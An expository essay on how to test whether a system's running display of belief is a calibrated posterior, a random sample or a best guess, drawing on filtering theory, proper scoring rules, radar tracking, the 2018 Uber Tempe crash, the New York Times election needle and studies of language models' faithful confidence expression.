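# Testing whether an AI's running displays of belief are calibrated posteriors or samples

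## What a running belief display can show: a posterior, a sample or a best guess

Many AI systems report on the world while they are still working on a task. A navigation system draws a dot on a map, an election model updates a candidate's chance of winning as votes are counted, and a language model may write pages of reasoning before it answers. A *running display* is any such output that a reader, whether a person or another program, may take as the system's current belief. Statisticians and engineers have tested such outputs for decades. Filtering theory describes how a belief should change as evidence arrives, and scoring rules grade a probability once the outcome is known. To apply either, the tester has to know whether the display is a posterior, a sample or a best guess, which is often hard to tell by looking at it.

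In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software had computed before the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reports that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the car hit her, but never classified her correctly. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* says that for about five seconds the system's label for her alternated between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object.

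An alternating label like this can be read in three ways. It may be the system's whole belief, in which case the software gave all its probability to a vehicle and, a moment later, all of it to a bicycle. It may be one possibility drawn at random from a belief spread over several, in which case the label could change even if the belief did not. Or it may be the top-ranked possibility, in which case two or three candidates ranked almost equally and kept trading the top position. The NTSB's full report describes a scheme that ranked the sensors and favored recent detections, which fits the third reading best. The path-prediction software treated each label as settled. Whenever the label changed, it dropped the object's tracking history and predicted a new path from the new category. Uber later changed the software to keep the history. The labels were only one factor in the crash, and the NTSB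 gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road.

The *posterior* is the probability distribution over the possibilities given all the evidence so far, for example 45% bicycle, 35% vehicle and 20% something else. A *sample* is one possibility drawn at random according to those probabilities, so "bicycle" would appear in about 45 of 100 draws. A *fresh sample* is drawn anew at every refresh of the display. A *committed sample* is one that the system keeps and builds on, as a language model builds on a sentence it has already written. A *best guess* is the single most probable possibility (the mode), shown without its probability, and in this example it would always be "bicycle". Ziegel points out in the lecture slides *Proper scoring rules* that a single-valued best guess does not quantify uncertainty. A single sample does not quantify it either.

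### A belief that changes with each reading

A *filter* is a procedure that updates a probability distribution over a hidden state each time new evidence arrives. For example, the hidden state might be whether a machine is sound or faulty. Between readings, the machine stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. A sensor gives an alarm with probability 0.8 if the machine is faulty and 0.2 if it is sound. The filter starts by giving each state a probability of 0.5, then alternates between two operations.

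The predict step carries the old belief across the gap between readings. If the probability of a fault was p, the probability just before the next reading is

q = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p),

because a machine that is faulty now either was faulty and stayed so, or was sound and broke. The update step then applies Bayes' rule to the reading:

after an alarm, p = 0.8q / (0.8q + 0.2(1 − q));

after a quiet reading, p = 0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8(1 − q)).

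The denominator is the probability the filter assigned to the reading before it arrived. The filter then discards the reading and keeps only the new p, which contains everything the past readings imply about the machine's present state.

Suppose the readings are alarm, alarm, quiet. The prediction from 0.5 is again 0.5, and the first alarm raises it to 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. Before the second reading the belief falls to 0.74, since the machine may have recovered in the meantime, and the second alarm raises it to 0.592/0.644 = 0.92. The third prediction is 0.84, and the quiet reading lowers it to 0.167/0.299 = 0.56. The fall from 0.92 to 0.56 after one contrary signal follows exactly from a sensor that errs one time in five and a machine that changes state one time in ten, even though it looks like an overreaction.

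### What each kind of display would put on the screen

The same filter could sit behind any of four screens.

| Display | After the first alarm | After the second alarm | After the quiet reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 80% faulty | 92% faulty | 56% faulty |
| Best guess | faulty | faulty | faulty |
| Fresh sample | "faulty" in 80% of runs | "faulty" in 92% of runs | "faulty" in 56% of runs |
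| Committed sample | "faulty" in 80% of runs | "faulty" in 84% of runs | "faulty" in 59% of runs |

The best guess stays the same throughout, although the belief behind it falls from 92% to 56%. The fresh sample reads "faulty" all three times with probability 0.80 × 0.92 × 0.56, or 41%, and in those runs its screen is identical to the best-guess screen. In the other runs it changes label at least once. Between the first and second readings, the label changes in 25% of runs, but given two alarms, the probability that the machine changed state is only 5%. An overseer (the person or program that watches the display and decides whether to trust, question or stop the system) who took each change of label for a change in the machine would therefore count five times as many changes as actually occur in that interval.

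A committed sample can begin as a true draw from the posterior and later depart from it, even when every step follows the right probabilities. Suppose the system draws a state after the first alarm, keeps it, and then draws each new state given the previous one and the latest reading. After the second alarm, the next draw has a 97% chance of being "faulty" if the first draw was "faulty", but only 31% if it was "sound". Weighting these by the probabilities of the two first draws, 0.80 and 0.20, gives 84%, against 92% for the posterior. The figures differ because the second alarm is also evidence about the machine's earlier state, and the system never revises its earlier draw.

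Refreshing the display without giving the system a new reading is a quick way to test whether it draws a fresh sample each time. A posterior or a best guess will stay the same, but at a belief of 0.8, ten fresh samples all agree only 11% of the time. The test misses a sample the system has committed to, because that also stays the same. Detecting one requires restarting the system from an earlier point so that it has to draw again.

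### The penalty for reading one kind as another

A *proper scoring rule* can measure how much a misreading worsens a forecast. It is a penalty on probability forecasts whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports its true belief. The rule is strictly proper if the true belief is the only report that reaches this minimum. The standard account, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), uses rewards instead of penalties, so its signs are reversed. The penalty form used here matches the scoringrules library's *The theory of proper scoring rules*.

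The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. (Gneiting and Raftery's version adds up the squared errors for both outcomes and is therefore twice as large.) Suppose the correct belief is p and the display reports r. The expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The term p(1 − p) comes from the randomness of the outcome, so no report can remove it. The term (r − p)² is the penalty for reporting something other than p. It is zero only when r = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The three displays differ only in the value of r.

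A posterior display reports r = p, so its expected penalty is p(1 − p). A sample, read as certainty, reports 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. Its average value of (r − p)² is also p(1 − p), which doubles the expected penalty to 2p(1 − p). A best guess, read as certainty, always reports the likelier state, so its expected penalty is the chance that this state is wrong, min(p, 1 − p). At p = 0.8, the expected penalties are 0.16 for the posterior, 0.32 for the sample and 0.20 for the best guess. Over the three steps of the machine example, the expected totals are 0.48, 0.96 and 0.72, in the same order.

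The doubling also occurs beyond two-state machines, and *Extending Model-x Framework to Missing Data* (2022) contains a short general proof. Given the evidence, the truth and the sample are independent draws from the same distribution, so the expected squared difference between them is twice that distribution's variance. The posterior average has an expected squared error equal to the variance. *Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold* (2026) derives the same factor for a much harder problem, recovering hidden communities in a network, and finds it to be exactly two at every signal strength. Better evidence reduces both errors by the same proportion, so a more capable system that shows one sample still has twice the expected squared error it would have if it showed its posterior average.

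*Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold* shows that the mode, or best guess, is still optimal when all that counts is whether the answer is exactly right. At p = 0.8, a best guess is right 80% of the time and a sample 68%. But counting only right answers is a poor way to judge beliefs, because the score depends only on which possibility came top. A display of 56% gets the same mark as a display of 99%, which is why Gneiting and Raftery class this zero-one score as proper but not strictly proper.

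Some natural-looking scores reward overstatement. One such score is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. If a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.8, it scores 0.68 on average by reporting 0.8 and 0.80 by reporting 1, so training or selecting a system on this score encourages it to replace its posterior with a best guess. Gneiting and Raftery show that this linear score has the same defect for forecasts of continuous quantities, where it encourages putting too much weight on the most likely values.

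The *logarithmic score* penalizes a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. At p = 0.8, the penalty for a posterior display is 0.22 if the machine is faulty and 1.61 if it is sound, or 0.50 on average (in natural logarithms). A sample read as certainty gives the other state a probability of zero, so its penalty for a miss is infinite. The sample is wrong 32% of the time at this belief, so its expected penalty is infinite too, and a single miss in a run of a million steps makes the total infinite. The Brier penalty for a miss is never more than 1. Reading the label as 99% instead of 100% reduces the logarithmic penalty for a miss to 4.6. At 99.9% it is 6.9, and each further nine adds another 2.3.

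*Prequential probability* (Dawid and Vovk, 1999) describes a betting game that gives the infinity a concrete meaning. A gambler starts with one pound. Each outcome multiplies the gambler's capital by the probability the gambler gave that outcome, divided by the probability the forecaster gave it. If the forecaster is a screen whose label is read as certainty, a gambler who gives the other state a small probability loses a little each time the screen is right and becomes infinitely rich the first time it is wrong. The same bet works against a best guess read as certainty. A reader who has only such a screen can learn from past runs how often a "faulty" label is right, and use that frequency as the probability of a fault when the label appears.

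### Scoring a display while it runs

These penalties are expectations, but an overseer has only one run of displays and outcomes. In *Present Position and Potential Developments*, Dawid (1984) proposed a way of judging forecasts from such a record and called it prequential, short for "predictive sequential". Dawid's slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, describe a forecaster who issues a forecast for the next outcome, observes the outcome, then moves forward one step and repeats. The penalties are added up, and the total is the grade. The one firm rule is "no peeping", which means that each forecast must be made before its outcome occurs.

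Even if the machine's true state is never revealed, the filter can be scored on the next sensor reading, because it implies a probability for that as well. In the example the filter gave an alarm probabilities of 0.50, 0.64 and 0.70 before the three readings. The logarithmic penalties for alarm, alarm, quiet are then 0.69, 0.44 and 1.21, a total of 2.34. This total is also the negative logarithm of 0.096, the probability that the filter's model gives to the whole sequence. Dawid shows that the running logarithmic score of a probability model always equals its negative log-likelihood, the usual statistical measure of how badly a model fits. Three readings are far too few to judge the filter, since a rival that gives every reading 50% would beat it here with a lower total of 2.08, even though the filter's model is by assumption the correct one.

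Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasts cover the same set of situations, because some seasons or places are easier to predict than others. The usual correction divides a system's improvement over a reference forecast by the greatest possible improvement, but the resulting score is generally improper even when the original score is proper.

Scores combine several qualities of a forecast in one number, and *calibration* is one of those qualities. Probabilities are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that about 70% of the things given a 70% probability turn out true. A calibrated display can still be uninformative. The machine in the example is faulty half the time in the long run, so a screen fixed at 50% is calibrated but gives no information about the machine's current state. Such a screen lacks *sharpness*, which is how concentrated the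 forecasts are. Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim of forecasting as maximizing sharpness while staying calibrated.

A sample can also satisfy the weakest form of calibration. Dawid and Vovk start from the requirement that the average gap between outcome and forecast shrink to zero over a long run. A fresh sample coded as 0 or 1 meets this requirement, because at a belief of 0.8 the label reads "faulty" in 80% of steps and the machine is faulty in 80% of steps. The sample fails if the steps are sorted by what the screen showed, because the machine is faulty in only 80% of the steps marked certainly faulty. Dawid's stricter version sorts the steps by any computable rule applied to earlier outcomes and forecasts. The fixed 50% screen also fails this version if an inspector reveals the machine's state after every step, because the machine is faulty 90% of the time on steps that follow a fault.

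For forecasts made in sequence, we can test whether the gaps are larger than chance would explain by dividing their sum by the square root of the sum of p(1 − p). If the forecasts are right, the result approximately follows a standard normal distribution. Suppose a display gives 80% on a hundred successive occasions and the event happens on 70 of them. The statistic is −10/4 = −2.5, and a calibrated display would be that far from zero in about one case in eighty. This test is useful because it requires no knowledge of how the system arrived at its numbers.

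All of this assumes a new outcome at every step. Many displays give a changing probability for one fixed question, such as who will win an election, so every penalty in the total depends on a single event. Before that event, we can instead test the display for the martingale property, which holds when the expected next belief about a fixed question equals the present belief. Displays that show many samples at once have their own scoring rules.

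### Matching the world and matching the system's own state

Dawid and Vovk's weak prequential principle requires that an assessment depend only on the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes observed. This suits an overseer who wants to know about the machine, because how the AI system produced the number is then irrelevant. The principle doesn't help an overseer who wants to know about the AI system itself, because whether a display matches what the system has computed internally depends on facts that the principle excludes.

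A display can match either the system's internal state or the world without matching both. Suppose the filter's designer believed the sensor was right 95% of the time when the true figure is 80%. After the first alarm, the filter holds 0.95 and the screen shows 95%. The display matches the internal state, but the machine turns out to be faulty in only 80% of such cases. If an engineer notices this and corrects the screen to 80% without changing the filter, the display matches the world but no longer matches the internal state. The corrected screen is better for a technician deciding whether to open the machine, but worse for someone predicting what an automatic shutdown will do if the shutdown still acts on the filter's 0.95.

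Testing whether a display matches the system's internal state requires some access to that state, which is easy to get with a filter because it stores its belief as a number. If the display shows a sample, the tester has to hold the state fixed, redraw many times and check that "faulty" comes up at the rate given by the stored probability.

Research on language models calls the match between a model's wording and its internal confidence *faithful calibration*. *MetaFaith* (2025) splits a response into assertions and gives each two scores from 0 to 1, one for how decisively the model words it and one for the model's internal confidence in it. It then subtracts the average absolute gap from 1, so perfect agreement scores 1. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) puts the baseline for wording unrelated to confidence at 0.5, and *Reinforcement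 Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) extends that baseline to any constant display. If internal confidence ranges evenly from 0 to 1, a constant display of certainty does score 0.5, but a constant display of 50% scores 0.75, even though it never changes with the model's confidence. A score in the 0.7s is therefore weak evidence that a model's wording follows its confidence, and a correlation between the two is stronger evidence.

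Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, studied seven models, most of them trained to write long reasoning before answering. They scored the wording of individual reasoning steps against three estimates of the model's internal confidence. The first combines the model's hidden states with its token probabilities, and the second uses token probabilities alone. The third is how often the next stretch of reasoning agrees with the original when the model is restarted ten times from the same partial reasoning. The faithfulness scores mostly fell between 0.64 and 0.78. Across whole reasoning traces, the correlation between wording and confidence was 0.63 for the estimate from token probabilities alone and 0.10 for the one based on restarts.

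In their results, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 worded its steps with an average decisiveness of 0.68 on a set of very hard expert questions. The three internal estimates of its confidence averaged 0.71, 0.73 and 0.65, so its wording roughly matched its internal state, but it got only 6% of the answers right. Decisiveness is only loosely comparable with accuracy, because high confidence in a step can be justified even when the final answer is wrong. Still, a gap this wide suggests that the model's tone is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct.

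Gani and colleagues found the opposite change, a more cautious tone with no loss of internal confidence, when they compared two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on graduate-level science questions. Fine-tuning on long reasoning traces lowered decisiveness from 0.80 to 0.46, while the two estimates of internal confidence they computed for this comparison rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89 and from 0.74 to 0.79. The tuned model wrote more hesitation and self-correction, and an overseer who took that for doubt would have been wrong.

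A filter stores one number that can be compared with its display, but a language model may have no such number. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, expressed an average confidence of 0.55 in its wording on the hard expert questions, while three internal estimates of its confidence were 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70. The wording was close to the token-probability estimate (0.61) but far too cautious by the hidden-state estimate (0.82). Gani and colleagues suggest that such models may have no single uncertainty signal that holds up across estimators.

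## Tracking filters: checking a display that claims to be a posterior

A radar tracker is easier to check than a language model because the software that draws the screen also stores the belief behind it. The screen shows a dot at the target's estimated position and an ellipse that should contain the target 95% of the time. Together they fully specify a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, so a viewer can reasonably take this running display for a posterior. Engineers have standard tests of whether the ellipse is the right size.

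### One sweep of the radar

Most such screens use a *Kalman filter*. It repeats the predict and update steps of the faulty-machine example, but for a quantity that varies continuously. If the motion is linear and all the noise is Gaussian, the posterior is always Gaussian too, so in one dimension the filter needs to store only a mean and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean).

Suppose the filter predicts that a target is at position 100, with variance 4, and that the radar's own error has variance 1. The radar reads 105. The *innovation* is the difference between a new measurement and what the filter predicted it would be, in this case 5. The update takes four lines:

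variance of the innovation = 4 + 1 = 5

gain = 4/5 = 0.8

new mean = 100 + 0.8 × 5 = 104

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

The gain is the share of the innovation that the filter attributes to the target rather than to radar error. The screen now shows a dot at 104 and a 95% interval from about 102.2 to 105.8. The target may move before the next sweep. If the random part of its motion has variance 3.2, the predicted variance returns to 4 and the next update has the same gain.

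The formula for the new variance does not include the reading of 105, so a reading of 101 or 130 would have produced an interval of the same width. The width depends only on what the designer assumed about the target's motion and the radar's noise, so a filter built on wrong assumptions draws a wrong ellipse with no visible sign of the error.

### Testing the innovations and the errors

The innovation can reveal such a mistake. Its square divided by its predicted variance is the *normalized innovation squared*, here 25/5 = 5. If the filter is correct, this number follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which has a mean of 1 and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. Even a correct filter produces a value of at least 5 about once in forty sweeps, so many sweeps together give better evidence than one.

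*Weak in the NEES?* (Chen, Heckman and colleagues, 2018) lists the conditions for a filter to be statistically consistent. Its estimation errors must average zero, and their actual size must match the variance the filter reports. Its innovations must also average zero, have the predicted variance and be uncorrelated in time.

Each condition on the innovations detects a different fault. If the target in the example drifts steadily by 2 units per sweep and the filter's model has no drift, the estimate lags behind and the innovations average 2.5 instead of zero. If the model includes too little noise, the innovations are larger than predicted. If the innovations are correlated, the filter is not using all the available information, because the last innovation could have helped predict the next one.

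Over 100 sweeps, the average normalized innovation of a correct filter falls between 0.74 and 1.30 in 95% of cases. Chen and colleagues call a filter "pessimistic" if its average is below this range, since its stated variance is too large, and "optimistic" if its average is above it. For readings with several components, the expected average equals the number of components, so it is 2 for a position on a map.

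These tests use only the radar's own readings, so they can't detect an error that shifts every reading equally. If the radar places everything 10 units too far away, the predictions shift with the readings and the innovations still look correct. To find that error, a tester needs the target's true position, from a simulation or a second instrument. The *normalized estimation error squared* is the squared distance between the estimate and the truth, divided by the stated variance. In one dimension it should also average 1, but with this radar it would average about 126. Testers usually average it over many independent simulated runs, because a filter's errors carry over from one sweep to the next even when the filter is correct.

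This second statistic also detects a display that shows samples. Suppose the tracker draws its dot at random from the posterior at every sweep. The expected squared error doubles, as in the machine example, from 0.8 to 1.6, and the normalized error averages 2. With 100 independent runs and an upper limit of 1.30, the sampled display fails more than 99% of the time. With 20 runs, the limit rises to 1.71 and the display fails only about 65% of the time.

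A dot at the posterior mean also scores 2 if the filter's displayed variance is half the true variance. Refreshing the screen without a new reading distinguishes this case from a sampled dot, because only a sampled dot moves.

Samples are much harder to detect without the true position. If the tester compares each reading with the previous sampled dot, the expected squared difference rises only from 5 to 5.8, and the average normalized innovation from 1 to 1.16. Reliable detection then takes several hundred sweeps.

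### Filters that pass and are still poor

Suppose the tracker in the example stops using its radar, leaves the dot where it was, and adds 3.2 to the variance at every sweep. After 100 sweeps the variance is about 321 instead of 0.8, and the 95% interval extends 35 units to each side. The normalized estimation error still averages exactly 1, because the stated variance equals the target's expected squared distance from the dot, so the display is calibrated but nearly useless. The correlation test on the innovations detects this failure, because a target 20 units to the right of a frozen prediction will probably still be on the right at the next sweep.

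Berry and Harlim (2013), in *Linear theory for filtering nonlinear multiscale systems with model error*, treat agreement between stated and actual error as necessary but not sufficient for good filtering. They studied filters that model only the slow part of a system with both slow and fast parts. Infinitely many settings of the simplified filter gave almost exactly the same stated variance as the best possible filter, but most of them gave poor estimates, so a tracking display can show an ellipse of the ideal size around a poor position estimate.

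Two errors can also cancel in an average. In *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization*, Chen, Biggie and colleagues (2023) simulated a target moving in a plane and compared a correct filter with a badly tuned one. The bad filter's measurement-noise setting was about 40% too low on one axis and nearly three times too high on the other. Its average normalized innovation over 100 runs was still 2, the correct value for two-component readings, because overconfidence on one axis offset underconfidence on the other. The spread of the values differed between the two filters, so Chen and colleagues recommend checking the statistic's variance as well as its mean.

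### What discarding readings does to the tests

Real radars sometimes return an echo from something other than the target. Walsh (2024), in *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering*, explains why a Kalman filter handles this badly. A Gaussian distribution puts only 0.3% of its probability more than three standard deviations from the mean, so the filter treats a reading far from its prediction as strong evidence that the target has moved. In the example, a false echo 30 units from the prediction would move the dot by 24 units and leave the interval as narrow as before. The next two good readings would reduce the error to about 5 units and then to about 1.

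Walsh describes three ways for a filter to handle outliers. It can detect them and discard or down-weight them, model them as coming from a separate source, or assume a noise distribution in which extreme readings are more likely. In Walsh's simulations, all four robust filters tested did better than the standard Kalman filter when outliers were present.

Discarding is simple and common. The tracker sets a limit, called a *gate*, and ignores any reading whose normalized innovation exceeds it. A gate at the 95% limit would reject the reading of 105 in the example. It would also distort the tests by leaving the largest innovations out of the average. The accepted innovations of a correct one-dimensional filter average 0.76, so a tester who expects 1 will wrongly conclude that the ellipse is too large. The gate can also hide a sampled display by lowering its average from 1.16 to below 1.

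*Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) derives the size of this effect. For two-component readings and a 95% gate, the average drops from 2 to 1.685. Trackers often have several echoes inside the gate and use the one nearest the prediction, which lowers the average further, to 0.91 with two equally plausible candidates.

The distortion matters most when software tunes the filter automatically. In simulations of 1,200 runs, a rule that adjusted the assumed measurement noise to bring the average of the accepted innovations back to 2 settled on 0.80 times the true noise. A smaller assumed noise narrows the gate, which then rejects more valid readings. The normalized estimation error, which should have averaged 4 for position and velocity in a plane, rose to 4.96. When Or compared the accepted innovations with the correct lower average, the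 tuned noise was 1.04 times the true value and the estimation error fell to 4.40. Even this corrected filter was somewhat overconfident about the target's state, so passing the innovation test does not guarantee passing the estimation-error test.

### Particle filters and the single hypothesis

A Kalman filter represents belief as a Gaussian, which has one peak, so it cannot represent a belief split between two roads that a car may have taken. *The Neural Particle Filter* (Kutschireiter, Surace and colleagues, 2016) notes that the general nonlinear filtering problem has no exact analytical solution, which is why engineers use *particle filters*. A particle filter stores many guesses about the hidden state, called particles. At each step it moves every particle at random according to the motion model, then weights each one by how well it predicted the new reading. It usually also resamples,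 copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low ones. The share of the total weight in any region approximates the posterior probability of that region.

For example, suppose three particles predict positions 98, 100 and 104, and the radar reads 105 with an error variance of 1. The particle at 104 receives more than 99.99% of the weight, which leaves the filter with practically one guess. If the filter had thousands of particles, many would lie near 104 and their spread would represent the remaining uncertainty.

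A filter with a single particle has no alternatives to weight or copy, so it can only adjust its one guess using the latest reading and treat the result as true. This is the committed sample from the machine example. In *The pigeon as particle filter* (2007), Daw and Courville proposed that animals learn in roughly this way.

Their evidence came from conditioning experiments, in which an animal learns that a signal predicts food. Gallistel and colleagues had reanalyzed the records of individual animals and found that a pigeon often starts responding abruptly, sometimes within one trial, and that its responses keep fluctuating afterwards. The average response of a group rises smoothly, much as a Kalman filter's estimate does, because it averages many sudden changes that happened at different times. Theorists had taken this smooth rise as a sign that each animal gradually updates a posterior.

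In Daw and Courville's model, each animal holds one definite value for how strongly the signal predicts food, and draws a new value after each trial. The model also assumes that the true relationship occasionally changes completely, with a probability of 7.5% per trial in their simulations. A very surprising trial makes the simulated animal likely to replace its old value with a new draw close to what it has just observed. The simulated animals learned in jumps, but their average learning curve was smooth, and the distribution of their learning speeds closely matched the pigeon data. Without the assumption of sudden changes, individual animals learned too gradually.

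They also simulated *backward blocking*, an effect that seems to require a full posterior. A subject first gets a light and a tone together, followed by food, and then the tone alone, followed by food. Afterwards the subject responds less to the light, although the light has not appeared again. An exact filter shows this effect because it stores the known total of the two signals' strengths, so more credit for the tone means less for the light. A simulated group of single-hypothesis learners showed it too. Learners who had credited the light had not predicted food after the tone alone, so they tended to draw new values, while those who had credited the tone kept theirs. The information about the total was held only in the spread of estimates across the group.

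Daw and Courville present this as a proof of concept. They think it would be highly maladaptive for animals never to track uncertainty, and they expect more realistic models to use more particles or a mixture of methods. Their result is still a warning for anyone who tests displays by averaging over runs, because the average can behave like a posterior even if every run shows one hypothesis with complete confidence.

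A committed sample can also be much less accurate than a fresh one. A single-particle learner ignores the uncertainty in its last guess, so it gives new evidence too little weight. At the noise levels in Daw and Courville's simulations, and without sudden changes, an exact Kalman filter eventually corrects 18% of each prediction error, while the single-particle learner corrects only 4%. The learner's expected squared error then settles at 5.6 times the posterior variance, compared with twice the variance for a fresh sample. In the radar example, the ratio for the learner is only 2.02, because the target moves so much between sweeps that old evidence matters little. Committing to a sample therefore reduces accuracy most when the hidden state changes slowly and a good filter would combine evidence from many readings.

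### The changing labels in the Tempe crash

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 also worked from one hypothesis at a time. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists each label the car's software gave her and the path it predicted from that label.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
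| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and unknown object | alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its label. The goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to travel along the lane. An unknown object had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Each change of label erased the woman's tracking history, so until 1.2 seconds before impact, each change made the software predict that she was standing still. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted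 that she would move along the lane. She was walking across the road, and by 3.9 seconds before impact she had crossed from the left-turn lanes into the lane beside the car's.

A filter that kept a distribution over labels would have stored her positions separately from her classification. A reading that looked like a bicycle would have raised the probability of "bicycle" and lowered the others, without erasing the evidence that she was moving sideways. The planner could have considered several paths at once and slowed down for one that had, say, a 20% probability. The stored positions would also have made the innovation tests possible, because those tests compare each reading with an earlier prediction, and an object treated as new has none. The predictions that she would travel along the lane would have failed repeatedly in the same direction, which is the kind of pattern the tests detect.

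This might not have been enough to prevent the crash. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero, and the software never gave pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the observed speed of an object it consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. The braking rules also mattered. Once the software recognized an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back braking for one second, and it was not designed to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the collision.

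Later simulations do not show how much the lost history contributed to the crash. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with the car's factory-installed emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. The NTSB reports that the car avoided her in 17 of them. Uber reran the crash with its software from September 2018, which classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time. That version kept an object's history, but it also allowed for pedestrians crossing mid-block and no longer delayed emergency braking. Uber tested these changes together, so the effect of keeping the history can't be separated from the effects of the others.

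## Live election forecasts: checking how much a displayed probability moves

Engineers can test a radar tracker's display repeatedly because each sweep gives a new reading, but an election forecast concerns a single event, whose outcome is known only once the forecast is no longer needed. Before then, a tester can still check how much the displayed probability moves, because there is a limit to how much a correct probability for a fixed question can move on average.

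The best-known display of this kind is the needle that The New York Times put on its website on election night in November 2016. According to Quartz's *It's okay to look at the New York Times election needle*, the needle showed Hillary Clinton with an 85% chance of winning at the start of the night and Donald Trump with a 95% chance by 10 p.m. Eastern time. It also quivered throughout, in a way unrelated to incoming votes.

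### A needle that moved without news

The forecast behind the needle changed only once every 30 seconds, and Quartz's *Those nerve-wracking New York Times dashboard fluctuations are not all real* reported that most of the small movements were random. Gregor Aisch, one of the designers, described the method in *Why we used jittery gauges in our live election forecast*. The model simulated many possible results, and the software moved the needle randomly between the 25th and 75th percentiles of those results. To make the movement look real, it used Perlin noise, a computer-graphics technique that imitates natural textures such as clouds. The range narrowed as the night went on, and by the end the gauges barely moved.

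The designers wanted the movement to show readers that the page was live. They also wanted it to convey uncertainty, because they thought most people cannot judge how much better an 85% chance is than a 75% chance. They feared that a motionless needle at the median outcome would look like a prediction of that one result.

Many readers mistook the jitter for changes in the forecast. One commenter under the designer's post complained that it implied a trend where none existed, and described being on a ferry with no phone signal and seeing the needle still move. Such readers were treating each new sample as a posterior, and a short note on the page might have prevented much of this confusion. Gregor Aisch agreed that the display needed a note and said the team had forgotten to add one, but he still defended the jitter and wanted to use it again.

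Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, put more of the blame on readers' expectations, because people who had learned to overlook the uncertainty in static charts had to face it on a night when they were already anxious. A display can cause some of this discomfort without any jitter. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Through a Live Elections Dashboard, Darkly*, showed 308 people a dashboard with live forecasts during the 2024 count. The forecasts slightly raised confidence in the vote count, but people the researchers interviewed afterwards felt that the forecasts had at first conveyed too much uncertainty.

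The jitter also left out half of the simulated outcomes, a problem that a note would not have solved. Suppose a candidate wins 60% of the simulations, and the needle on a vote-margin gauge shows only the middle half of the simulated margins, in proportion to how often they occur in the simulations. The needle then spends (0.60 − 0.25)/0.50, or 70%, of its time on that candidate's side. For a candidate who wins 70% of the simulations, the share is 90%, and from 75% upward the needle never crosses to the other side. A reader who judged the odds by watching the needle would therefore mistake an 85% chance for a certainty. The gauge also shaded the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which was a better guide to the possibility of an upset.

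The Times turned off the needle's jitter for all its 2017 forecasts. It restored the jitter in March 2018 with a switch to turn it off, but FlowingData's *Needle of uncertainty* (2018) quotes a warning from Nate Cohn and Josh Katz of the Times that using the switch would only hide the uncertainty. The Times announced five needles for that year's midterms: one for the chance of controlling the House, one for the range of House seats each party could hold, one for the national popular vote and two for the Senate (The Week, *The New York Times has 5 different election needles for the midterms*, 2018).

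Before the 2020 election, the Sun Journal (2020) reported that the needle would not return, but the Times ran needles for three states. The next day, CJR's *New York Times public editor* (2020) called for their retirement. The Times relaunched the needle in 2022 and promised to tell readers when it didn't know, in a statement reprinted by the blog Joe.My.God. (2022). In 2024 the graphics team hoped to show a presidential needle and seven more for the swing states. The Reuters Institute's *Moving the needle* quotes the team's deputy editor as saying that they would publish only if the data were good enough. On election day, Poynter (2024) reported that the needle was back, provided its technical support worked.

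### Why a correct forecast has no predictable drift

Suppose a candidate must win two of the last three counties, and each county is an independent coin toss. The chance of winning is 50%. If the candidate takes the first county it rises to 75%, and if not it falls to 25%. The two are equally likely, so the expected next belief is 50%, the same as the present one. This is the martingale property, and it holds for any fixed question and any kind of evidence. If the present probability of a win is p and the next report may be any of several results e, the average of the next belief over those results is

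Σ P(e) × P(win | e) = Σ P(win and e) = P(win) = p.

A forecaster who expects to be more confident of a win tomorrow should therefore be more confident today.

The martingale property fails for beliefs about a state that itself changes. In the faulty-machine example, the filter gave a 92% probability of a fault after the second alarm, but its expected belief after the next reading was only 84%, because the machine might recover in between. "Faulty now" refers to a different moment at each step. Whether the machine was faulty at the second alarm is fixed, so a correct belief about that does have the martingale property.

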